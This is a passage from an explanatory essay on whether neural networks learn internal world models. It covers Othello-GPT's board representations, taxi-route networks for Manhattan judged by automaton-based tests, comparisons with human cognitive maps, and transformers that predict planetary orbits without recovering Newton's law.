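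But a network can have many local rules and still have a board. The neuron for A4 contributes to the board, and other neurons use the board to identify legal moves. Even a compact method might look like a collection of local rules in a network. A programmer could write a short loop to check every square in every direction, but a network that makes all its checks at once would need a separate copy of the check for each place on the board. Better evidence that the network uses heuristics is that some of its rules give wrong answers and depend on others to correct them.

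Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched systematically for local rules using decision trees, which predict a neuron's activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. The other neurons probably take part in computations spread across more neurons, or follow rules too long for the trees to capture.

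The researchers then switched off the neurons for one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the central squares, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the positions containing that pattern. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of positions. The neurons therefore do much of what their rules describe. But the network's overall accuracy on the targeted positions fell only from 99.995% to 99.8%, so other parts must also contribute to its predictions.

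The network also seems to rely less on the complete board late in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which probes could read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which all the leading move predictions were legal. From around move 30, the predictions were sometimes legal at an earlier layer than the full board was readable, and this became more common as the game went on. There are fewer empty squares by then, and each is more likely to be playable, so simpler rules may be enough. The probes also became less accurate. But changing the network's internal board after move 30 still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the change. The network may use both methods, or make an early guess from simple rules and refine it with the board.

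Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability the network gave to illegal moves rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and could tell apart moves to occupied squares, moves that trapped nothing and moves that were legal only for the other player. A person who knows the rules would make the same distinctions. But the researchers did not test whether changing these representations would make the network break a particular rule, and left that to future work.

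### Larger models and more games

Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with about 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the models made illegal moves when predicting one move or two consecutive moves. The table gives the range of these error rates across the seven models when they had no earlier training on language.

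| Random games in training set | Error, one move | Error, two moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 35.6 to 73.6% | 71.2 to 88.2% |
| 20,000 | 23.7 to 37.8% | 63.1 to 77.1% |
| 200,000 | 13.6 to 21.2% | 43.6 to 48.6% |
| 2 million | 7.7 to 16.3% | 26.4 to 36.3% |
| Full set (over 23 million) | Below 0.1% | 2.8 to 5.5% |

With enough games, all seven models learned to predict single moves almost perfectly, so the result does not depend on one small network. Predicting two moves was harder, even with the full set of games. Earlier training on language often made the models worse at Othello.

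Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal representations by using a linear transformation to align one model's final-layer activations with another's, then measuring their similarity. For random games, the similarity ranged from 72.6% to 97.2% when the alignment method received no matching pairs of positions. They consider this stronger evidence of a world model than the earlier probes provided.

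That conclusion seems too strong. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and in the random games they still made illegal predictions 27 to 38% of the time. Their activations could be similar because they learned the same incomplete statistics about moves. The final layer is also where a network prepares its output, so models trained to predict the same moves should resemble each other there, whether or not they represent the board. Intervening on the larger models would be a better test.

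### How a human player differs

A person can learn the rules of Othello in a few minutes, whereas the models in Yuan and Søgaard's experiment still made many illegal moves after 2 million games. But the person has someone to explain the rules and usually a board to look at, so a fairer comparison would be with someone who saw only lists of moves and had to work out that they came from a board game. Even so, once that person had found the rule, they could apply it to every square at once.

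The person can also apply the rule to a new board. Mitchell gives the example of a 10 × 10 board and thinks a collection of local rules would not easily adapt to it. Othello-GPT could not process a game on that board because it has no symbols for the extra squares. If researchers added the symbols, the network would presumably need more training to learn rules for the new squares, while a person could start playing immediately.

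A human player also has a purpose and can imagine moves before making them. Training Othello-GPT on random games does not reward it for choosing winning moves over losing ones. The interventions show that it can respond correctly to a board that researchers have altered, which is a limited form of counterfactual prediction. This does not establish that it imagines possible moves and works through the opponent's replies.

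People use heuristics too, so a network that combines an internal model of the board with heuristics could still work somewhat as people think. Mitchell expects that people combine abstract models with rules of thumb but cannot learn nearly as many specific rules as a large network can. She suggests that limited memory, speed and energy force people to find more general models. Beckmann and Queloz count the use of many different mechanisms in parallel among the ways language models differ from people.

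Othello-GPT also seems to use heuristics for different purposes than a human player normally would. A person might follow a rule such as "take the corners" to choose between moves, while the network seems to use heuristics to decide what colour a disc is and whether a move is legal. A person can check whether a move is legal by following the line from one disc to the next, but researchers have not found a general procedure like this in the network.

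## Manhattan taxi routes: good directions from an impossible map

Researchers found Othello-GPT's board by examining its activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed tests that use only a network's outputs. They trained networks to give taxi directions in Manhattan and concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map, although nearly every turn the networks predicted was legal. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the same networks and found a good map in one of them.

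### Three kinds of route

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each training example named an origin and a destination, then listed the turns between them as compass directions (such as N or SW), followed by an end marker. The networks did not receive the map.

The researchers trained a separate transformer on each of three datasets. The first had 2.9 million shortest routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. For the second, they lengthened streets at random, as traffic might, and recalculated the shortest routes, producing 31 million "noisy" ones. The third had 91 million random walks from intersection to intersection, with no intended destination.

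All three networks gave valid routes for 96 to 99% of new origins and destinations. The first network's routes were the shortest possible 97% of the time.

### The city as an automaton

A finite automaton reads a sequence one symbol at a time. Each symbol moves it to a new state, unless the symbol is not valid in the current state, in which case the automaton rejects the sequence. For the taxi, a state is the current intersection paired with the destination, which gives about 21 million states. The symbols are the eight compass directions and the end marker.

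Vafa and colleagues define a world model by comparing the network with this automaton. Let L<sup>W</sup>(q) be all the continuations that the automaton W accepts from state q, and L<sup>m</sup>(s) all those that the network m can generate after the sequence s. The network has recovered the automaton if

L<sup>W</sup>(q) = L<sup>m</sup>(s)

for every state q and every sequence s that leads to it.

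A network that always got the set of legal next turns exactly right would meet this definition, but a network can almost always predict a legal move and still be far from meeting it. In Vafa and colleagues' example, cumulative Connect-4, two players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model that represents nothing about the board and always gives each column a probability of one seventh can only be wrong when some column is full. If each column holds up to 1,000 discs, it can contain any number from 0 to 1,000, so the share of positions with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or 99.3%.

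The Myhill-Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, suggests a better test. Two sequences belong to the same group if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. A finite automaton can describe a set of valid sequences only if the number of groups is finite, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. Any two of its states therefore differ in at least one valid continuation, which may be long. Suppose each column can hold 1,000 discs, and the first column holds 990 in one position and 995 in another, with the other columns empty. The same moves are legal in both positions until five more discs have gone into the first column. A sixth then fits only in the position that started with 990.

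Vafa and colleagues turned this into two tests:

- The *compression* test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first route, then check whether the network would also accept them after the second. It accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. The pair fails if the network rejects even one continuation.
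- The *distinction* test uses two routes that lead to different states. Recall is the share of the continuations that truly separate the two states that the network also accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the network's own separating continuations that are correct.

Both tests are necessary. The Connect-4 model would score 100% on compression, because it treats all positions alike, but its distinction recall is zero.

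### Scores, a reconstructed map and detours

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection read by a linear probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Noisy shortest | Nearly 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk network could tell different places apart, but half the time it failed to treat two routes to the same place alike. Its score on this test, called compression, was 100% when the researchers compared only the next turn instead of whole continuations.

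They also tried to draw the map that each network's directions implied. They kept the intersections in their true positions and had the network generate 6,400 routes. Their program drew the real streets wherever a route was valid. At each illegal turn, it added the false street that let the route follow as many of the remaining directions as possible. The resulting map for the random-walk network has streets that start in one compass direction and end up in another, and many that would need flyovers to cross other streets.

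A few random errors in the network's directions could in principle produce such a map. The researchers took correct routes and changed directions at random until the share of routes with errors matched the network's. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one. This rules out isolated random errors as the explanation, but not every error that a network with a good map could make. An error in its record of the taxi's position, for instance, might make several later directions wrong.

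In a more practical test, the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones that still left a possible route to the destination. The table shows the share of routes that remained valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

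In a harsher version, the researchers replaced turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. When they replaced 1% of turns, the shortest-path network completed 66% of its routes. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of routes that long would have had at least one replaced turn. About a third of routes failed, so a single replacement was probably enough to make most of the affected routes fail. The random-walk network still completed 51% of its routes when they replaced three-quarters of its turns.

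### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also tested the two Othello networks from Li, Hopkins and colleagues' study. In Othello, compression means treating two openings alike if they lead to the same board. The network trained on random games scored 98% for compression, 99% for distinction precision and 100% for recall. The network trained on expert games scored 0%, 65% and 27%. When the researchers replaced 10% of moves with random legal ones, the random-game network completed 97% of its games without an illegal move, and the expert-game network completed 5%.

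The high scores show that a network trained only on sequences can pass these tests. They are also consistent with the results of the interventions on Othello-GPT's internal board, which used the network trained on random games.

In the third application, the researchers gave large language models seating puzzles with three people, three seats and statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". A state is the set of seating arrangements that remain possible. Two lists of statements that lead to the same state should allow the same further statements, so the researchers asked the models which statements could follow each list.

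GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but scored only 21% for compression and 56% for distinction recall. The 110-billion-parameter version of Qwen 1.5 had the best compression score, 53%, although the paper's text says no model exceeded 40%.

These scores may understate how accurate the models' individual answers were. A model failed a pair of lists if it gave inconsistent answers about any one of five further statements. If it judged each statement correctly 90% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would pass only about 37% of pairs. The wording of the prompt may also matter. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025), which evaluates language models on chess positions, warns that changes in phrasing can substantially alter the results of its own method. The puzzle results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about current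 ones. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues found similar inconsistency in other older models when they made small changes to conversations.

### How strict should the standard be?

A network gives every token at least a tiny probability, so the researchers need a threshold below which they treat a token as rejected. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* criticizes this threshold as ad hoc. The choice of threshold does affect the scores. In a smaller set of trials, the random-walk network's compression score was 16% with a threshold of 10%, 46% with 1%, 79% with 0.01% and 99% with 0.0001%. At the lowest threshold, its distinction recall fell to 11%, because almost any token then counted as accepted.

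Vafa and colleagues conclude that the random-walk network's world model is incoherent at every threshold. But at a threshold of 0.01%, it scored 79% for compression, 100% for distinction precision and 97% for recall, much better than in their main table. The shortest-path network scored only 36%, 29% and 29% at that threshold. The choice of threshold therefore greatly affects how good the random-walk network looks, but not which network looks better.

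Another objection is that no learner can be guaranteed to recover a language exactly from examples alone, even if a finite automaton can describe the language. E. Mark Gold proved this in 1967. *Verification of the Implicit World Model* therefore tests only for soundness, meaning that the network always chooses a legal move. In its test, which needs no threshold, an adversary plays legal chess moves against the network and tries to provoke an illegal reply.

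None of the 24 chess networks in that study was sound. One, trained on 10 million random games, made an illegal move in 67% of attacks when the adversary moved at random, and in 97% when the adversary chose moves that made illegal replies more likely. So networks do not necessarily look better when judged by soundness, a looser standard than exact recovery.

It also seems unfair to test a network on all legal moves if its training examples contained only good ones. The shortest-path network's training data included no taxis driving away from their destinations without a reason, and nothing in it distinguished an inefficient turn from an impossible one. Expert Othello games have the same limitation. This gap in the data could explain much of the low distinction recall, since the network might reject a legal continuation because no efficient driver would take it. It is a weaker explanation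 for the compression scores, because two taxis at the same intersection with the same destination have the same best route, however they got there.

Random walks show a network many more of the possible turns, and they led to much better results in both the taxi and Othello experiments. The chess results were mixed. Against an adversary that moved at random, a network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11% of attacks, far less often than the network trained on random games. But when the adversary played the moves the network rated most probable, the network trained on human games made an illegal move in 29% of attacks, compared with 17% for the one trained on random games. The training sets also differed in size.

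Longer training may also help. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained smaller networks on the same random walks, but went through the data six times instead of once. An ordinary network scored 65% for compression and completed 85% of routes when random detours replaced 75% of its turns. They trained another network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token, which should encourage it to summarise the past consistently. This network scored 71% for compression and completed 95% of routes with the same rate of detours. Its reconstructed map had only a few false streets, mostly short ones.

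The improvement in compression may not be real. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the networks from that study, they got compression scores of 52% and 56%, compared with 52% for Vafa and colleagues' random-walk network. But the smaller networks handled adversarial detours better, succeeding about 78% of the time compared with 63%.

### A good map and a lost taxi

A map drawn from a network's directions can look wrong because the network's internal map is bad or because the map is good but the network loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the original random-walk network to find out which was the case.

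For each intersection, they averaged the activations from many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections. This gave each intersection its own direction in the activations. For 99.6% of intersections, checking which direction was strongest correctly identified the taxi's current intersection at least 90% of the time. They then trained one linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. At intersections left out of training, the probes were right for 89% of legal turns.

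To test whether the network used this information, the researchers picked two intersections next to the same destination, each needing a different final turn. With the taxi at one intersection, they replaced that intersection's direction in the activations with the other's. In 93% of 200 cases, the network chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It chose that turn in 8% of cases when they used random intersections instead, and never when they left the activations alone. This is the same sort of evidence as flipping a disc on Othello-GPT's internal board.

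The network also has what the researchers call a goal compass, a pattern in its activations that represents the direction of the destination. The network's ability to head toward a destination is separate from its ability to make legal turns. When the researchers removed the goal compass, over 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of the most distant destinations the network reached fell from 94% to 23%.

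The illegal turns came largely from unusually demanding test routes. Their origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the random walks used for training, which mostly stay close to where they began. In the test, a taxi that had already made at least 60 moves was sometimes still 20 or more moves from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test, but they accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

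The network represents more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping directions, most of them packed into 244 dimensions. In unfamiliar situations, the signal for the true intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it. The network then predicts a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. Many of these brief location errors still lead to a legal turn, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions.

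This also changes the meaning of the compression score, which mostly reflected errors further along the route rather than a failure to recognise that two routes had reached the same place. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and could read the correct shared intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 98% for destinations 1 to 4 moves away and 17% for those more than 60 moves away. The longest continuations had about 85 moves, so a pair had to pass the test on about 2,500 predictions.

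If the network's only problem were losing track of its location, correcting its location should have fixed its directions. When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of test routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, success under adversarial detours from 63% to 72%, and compression from 52% to 69%. These gains are substantial, but many failures remain. The change may have been too weak to fix the signal completely, or the network may have other problems. Either way, Vafa and colleagues were right that the network's directions are fragile, but their reconstructed map does not show what the network represents.

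Their conclusion is better supported for the other two networks. The same method reliably identified only 13% of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the noisy one, and the probes for streets did badly too. Both networks had a working goal compass, so they may have learned to head roughly the right way along familiar kinds of route. A different linear probe read the current position from the shortest-path network with 92% accuracy, but changing the activations along that probe's directions produced the expected turn only about a fifth of the time. These networks may still have a map in a form the researchers did not look for, as happened when researchers looked for black and white discs in Othello.

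### Human maps can be impossible too

People's mental maps are not always coherent either. In 2017, William Warren and colleagues had volunteers explore a virtual hedge maze through a headset. *Metric information in cognitive maps* describes the maze's two invisible "wormholes", which instantly moved a person to another part of the maze and rotated them by 90°. No flat map could show such a maze correctly, yet only one of the fifty participants reported noticing anything odd about the space.

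The participants memorised where objects were in the maze. The walls then vanished, and participants had to walk straight from one object to where they thought another was. Warren and colleagues reasoned that this maze should be harder to learn than a normal one for people who rely on an ordinary map, with consistent distances and angles, but not for people who remember a graph, meaning a set of places and the paths between them. *Metric information in cognitive maps* uses the same data to examine whether people instead fit the maze into an ordinary but distorted map.

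Muryy and Glennerster (2021), in *Route selection in non-Euclidean virtual environments*, found that people could usually take the shortest route to a remembered object in an impossible maze. An earlier study had shown that people in such a maze make large errors when they point towards objects they can't see, so anyone who drew a map from their pointing would conclude that they were lost.

So a map with impossible geometry doesn't prove that a person or network can't represent a place well enough to get around it. The automaton tests don't require sensible geometry either. A maze with wormholes has a definite set of places and a definite result for each turn, so an automaton can describe it, and a person who had learned where every turn led would pass both tests. The wormholes were really in the maze, though. The false streets in the reconstructed map of Manhattan count against the network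 because they don't exist, not because they would need flyovers.

People also seem to cope with detours. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let people explore a new environment freely and then asked them to find their way to targets. The routes and detours they took most often were ones they had not travelled while learning. Chrastil and Warren propose that people remember a graph labelled with rough local distances. The random-walk network, which also learned by wandering, comes closest to this, while the shortest-path network is more like someone who has memorised a few routes and can't recover from a wrong turn.

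None of these experiments gave people the compression test, and human drivers would surely fail it if they had to judge some 2,500 turns from memory without a mistake. Drivers can also see which turns are possible and read street signs when lost, while the network gets only the origin, the destination and the list of turns so far. A fairer comparison would be with a blindfolded passenger who hears each turn announced and, after sixty turns, has to name the corner the taxi has reached. Most people would probably do worse at this than the random-walk network.

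The driver's map is easier to change, though. A driver who hears on the radio that a street is closed can plan around it before setting out. The network has no symbol for a closed street, so it could only receive that information when somebody overruled one of its turns.

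## Planetary orbits: accurate predictions without Newton's law

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested how a network trained on one task generalised after learning a new one from a few examples, whereas the taxi study's automaton tests examined how well networks did their original task. The main example was a transformer that predicted the orbits of planets very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force on a planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravitation.

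### Learning orbits from coordinates

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded the positions of all the bodies every week or every six months as one long sequence of coordinates. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun). The researchers divided each axis into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and gave every bin an arbitrary symbol.

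A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict a planet's next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. When it predicted 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet stayed still.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its star as

F = G·m₁·m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A planet twice as far from the star therefore feels a quarter of the force. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine everything that happens next. These quantities make up the state, and the researchers wanted to know whether the network used it.

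### How the inductive-bias probe works

A learner that has seen only a few examples must guess the rest, and its guesses reveal its inductive bias. A network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend only on the state of that world. Vafa and colleagues test for this with an "inductive-bias probe", which, unlike the probes in earlier sections, does not read the network's activations.

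Their simplest world is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network sees only a list of moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both leave the walker at position 2. The test has four steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Fine-tune the network on 100 lists of moves, each with the label of the position where the walker ends up.
3. Have the network label other lists of moves.
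4. Go back to the original network and repeat with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Let m̂<sub>D</sub>(x) be the network's answer for input x after fine-tuning on dataset D, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The function 1(a, b) equals 1 if a and b are the same and 0 otherwise, and E is an average over datasets and pairs of inputs. The two measures are

R-IB = E[1(m̂<sub>D</sub>(x), m̂<sub>D</sub>(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

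D-IB = 1 − E[1(m̂<sub>D</sub>(x), m̂<sub>D</sub>(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

R-IB measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to inputs that lead to the same state. D-IB measures how consistently it gives different answers to inputs that lead to different states. A network has to do well on both, as with compression and distinction in the taxi study. Different states often share a label by chance, so the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

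Orbits vary continuously, so the researchers replaced "same answer" with a measure of how close two answers are:

Î(x, x′) = −E<sub>D</sub>[(m̂<sub>D</sub>(x) − m̂<sub>D</sub>(x′))²].

They calculated the same quantity for an oracle, a simple learner that receives the true state instead of the coordinates. If the network generalised as the oracle did, the two values would match for every pair of orbits, and a graph of one against the other would follow a 45° line.

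For this test, the researchers fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets, each with a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state as its output. The results were far from the line. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

### The laws that came out

The researchers then tested force directly by fine-tuning the network on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points on each orbit. The network predicted the force vectors at the remaining points poorly. An oracle that averaged the forces at the two labelled points with the most similar states predicted them well.

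In a larger experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predictions. The formula could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions, calling each sample a galaxy.

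| Sample | Formula recovered from the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 don't include distance. Their values always lie between 0.54 and 1, so the strongest possible force would be less than twice the weakest. Orbits in the simulated systems ranged from 0.3 to 42 astronomical units, and that difference alone changes the true force by a factor of nearly 20,000. Symbolic regression on the oracle's predictions recovered Newton's law all five times.

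The table is good evidence that the network did not apply Newton's law, but weak evidence that it used several other laws instead. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network and the same pool of test points. If the network's predictions follow no simple formula, the program may settle on a different bad fit for each sample.

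The researchers also gave a version of the task to three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun, gave an "outcome" for ten of them, and asked for the remaining outcomes. The researchers did not tell the models that the outcomes were forces. In the published example, the planet is at (−26.06, −7.01) when the outcome is 0.00002908. Multiplying the outcome by the squared distance from the sun, about 728, gives 0.0212, and the next labelled point gives the same result. A model that detected this pattern could calculate the missing outcomes by dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at each point.

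Most of the models' answers were poor. Symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁ for both o3 and Gemini, and a formula containing only m₂ for Claude. The experiment covered five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Othello boards and their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also tested five kinds of network on the walker and on Othello: transformers, two older designs that read a sequence one symbol at a time (RNN and LSTM), and two newer ones that work similarly (Mamba and Mamba-2). After training on moves, every network's top prediction was legal at least 99% of the time in both worlds.

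For the walker, scores fell as the researchers lengthened the line from two positions to five, and the transformer consistently did worst. For Othello, they gave each board a random label and used 210 openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders, so a network could not score well just by recognising which moves the players had made.

| Network | R-IB, not pretrained | R-IB, pretrained | D-IB, not pretrained | D-IB, pretrained |
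|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

Pretraining on Othello games made four of the five networks better at treating identical boards alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart, which D-IB measures. One reason may be that the networks tended to group boards by their legal next moves. To test this, the researchers calculated D-IB separately for different boards that shared the same legal moves and for those that didn't. The transformer scored 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and the other networks also scored lower when the moves were the same. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to draw the board, the boards they drew were often wrong but still had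 the right set of legal moves.

The grouping is only a tendency. A network that represented only the legal moves would have scored close to zero on boards with the same legal moves.

These results need not conflict with the interventions on Othello-GPT, in which changing the internal board changed the predicted moves. A network can use a board to predict moves and still not use it when it learns an unrelated label from 100 examples. The researchers' own transfer tests also suggest that pretraining taught the network something useful about the board. They trained transformers to judge which colour had more discs, and the pretrained one was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

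### What fine-tuning can reveal

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* suggests that a failure to encode Newton's laws would be powerful evidence that today's AI models can't understand the world. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from a fairly small network trained only on coordinates. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says more cautiously that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

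Fine-tuning also changes the network, so a bad result may reflect the new training rather than what the network had learned before. The scores do depend on the amount of new training. Fine-tuning the Othello transformer on 500 examples instead of 10 raised its D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85 and lowered its R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58. Vafa and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that people use these models by adapting them to new tasks. A reasonable reading is that the method tests whether knowledge is readily available for a new task, so a network could fail and still contain the knowledge in some form.

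The comparison with the oracle was also uneven. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so the coordinates contain very little information about it. The oracle was given the masses. The researchers partly compensated by including two labelled points from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the network had to store the information from those points, for a thousand systems, in its weights, while the oracle could look up similar examples.

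Two other results are harder to explain this way. The researchers trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their paths reveal both masses. The recovered formula was F ∝ m₁ × 1/exp(r), in which the force weakens with distance, but not as the inverse square. In the experiment with our solar system, the researchers scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of mass. The network only had to point each arrow at the Sun and make it longer when the planet was closer, and it still did badly.

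### Predicting an orbit without a force

Training may not lead a network to represent force if the network can predict orbits without it. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another, so every simulated orbit was an ellipse. They generated the positions with Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. A network could predict the whole orbit from the ellipse and how fast the planet moved along it, and nothing in the training data would favour a method based on force.

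Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that networks learn something like this under some conditions, and that a different design leads networks to represent force. They first examined how the original network represented position. Because every bin started as an arbitrary symbol, the network had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins were close together. When the researchers tried to read the coordinates from the network's embeddings with a weighted sum, they got an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

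They studied this problem using a simpler dataset of waves and found that the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33,

where D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins would therefore require about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. With 7,000 bins, the gains from extra data eventually slowed.

Liu and colleagues think a network with a poor map of space cannot learn Newton's law, because the force depends on distance. This claim may be too strong, because the original network predicted positions very precisely. It must have encoded position precisely somewhere, even if a weighted sum of the embeddings could not recover it.

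To solve this, the researchers gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers rather than bins. Small errors then built up as the networks made predictions from their own earlier predictions, and the predicted planet sometimes fell into the Sun. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, and these networks predicted orbits better than those that used bins.

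Even so, the researchers could not clearly read force from the network's activations until they also limited how much of the orbit it received as input. They trained networks that used the last 100 positions and others that used only the last two, then tried to read two sets of quantities from the activations with linear probes.

| Positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
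|---|---|---|
| Last 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Last 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse but enough to apply Newton's mechanics. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the acceleration *a* caused by the star's pull. A network given only two positions must find that last term, while one given 100 positions can fit the ellipse instead. Fitting the ellipse also gave better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise.

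This is good evidence that design affects what a network represents, but weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. The equation above can be rearranged to give the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe could recover the direction of the force from any accurate network that kept all three in its activations. That would not explain the result for the strength of the force, which is not a weighted sum of positions. But every star in the dataset had the same pull, so the experiment could not show whether a network would learn how force depends on mass. The researchers acknowledge that they must know what to look for when they use a probe, and that the network never produces an equation.

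*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) kept the bins and the long context but changed other parts of the training. In one version, the network predicted a planet's movement relative to its star. The researchers also trained it so that its internal state for a planet at one moment, combined with the planet's movement, would predict its internal state at the next. They then fine-tuned it on 25 labelled forces per orbit and compared the force directions it predicted with the true ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle.

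The average score was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for an ordinary network. The advantage remained when the researchers changed the orbits without training the networks further. For example, with the star's mass doubled, the scores were 0.413 and 0.271. But a score of 0.544 corresponds to an arrow pointing about 57° off the star's direction, and these results came from one pretrained network of each kind. Christou and colleagues did not test whether the predicted strength of the force changed correctly with mass.

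Building more physics into a network can help it learn Newton's law of gravitation. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues, who recovered the law in 2023 from a network whose design already included Newton's laws of motion.

### Kepler before Newton

Johannes Kepler announced in 1609 that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus. In 1687, Isaac Newton published the law of gravitation that explains those ellipses. In between, astronomers could predict orbits very well without knowing what force produced them, and Kepler had still done more than memorise observations. Liu and colleagues call their networks "Keplerian" if they represent the shape of the orbit and "Newtonian" if they represent force.

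By this comparison, a network's ability to predict orbits accurately without representing force is an achievement, not a sign that it is broken. It is also unreasonable to expect a network to find Newton's law from orbits it can predict without that law. Newton had more evidence, since he could compare the Moon's motion with that of objects falling on Earth.

But the comparison only partly excuses the network. Kepler's ellipses are a compact description that applies to every planet. Liu and colleagues found such a description in their own networks, not in the one that Vafa and colleagues trained, which might have used a less tidy method. Kepler's description also includes the Sun's direction and the planet's distance from it, which is all a learner needs to draw the scaled force arrows. A person who saw a few of those arrows would probably notice that they all pointed at the Sun and were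 longer when the planet was nearer to it, and could sketch the rest without having heard of Newton.

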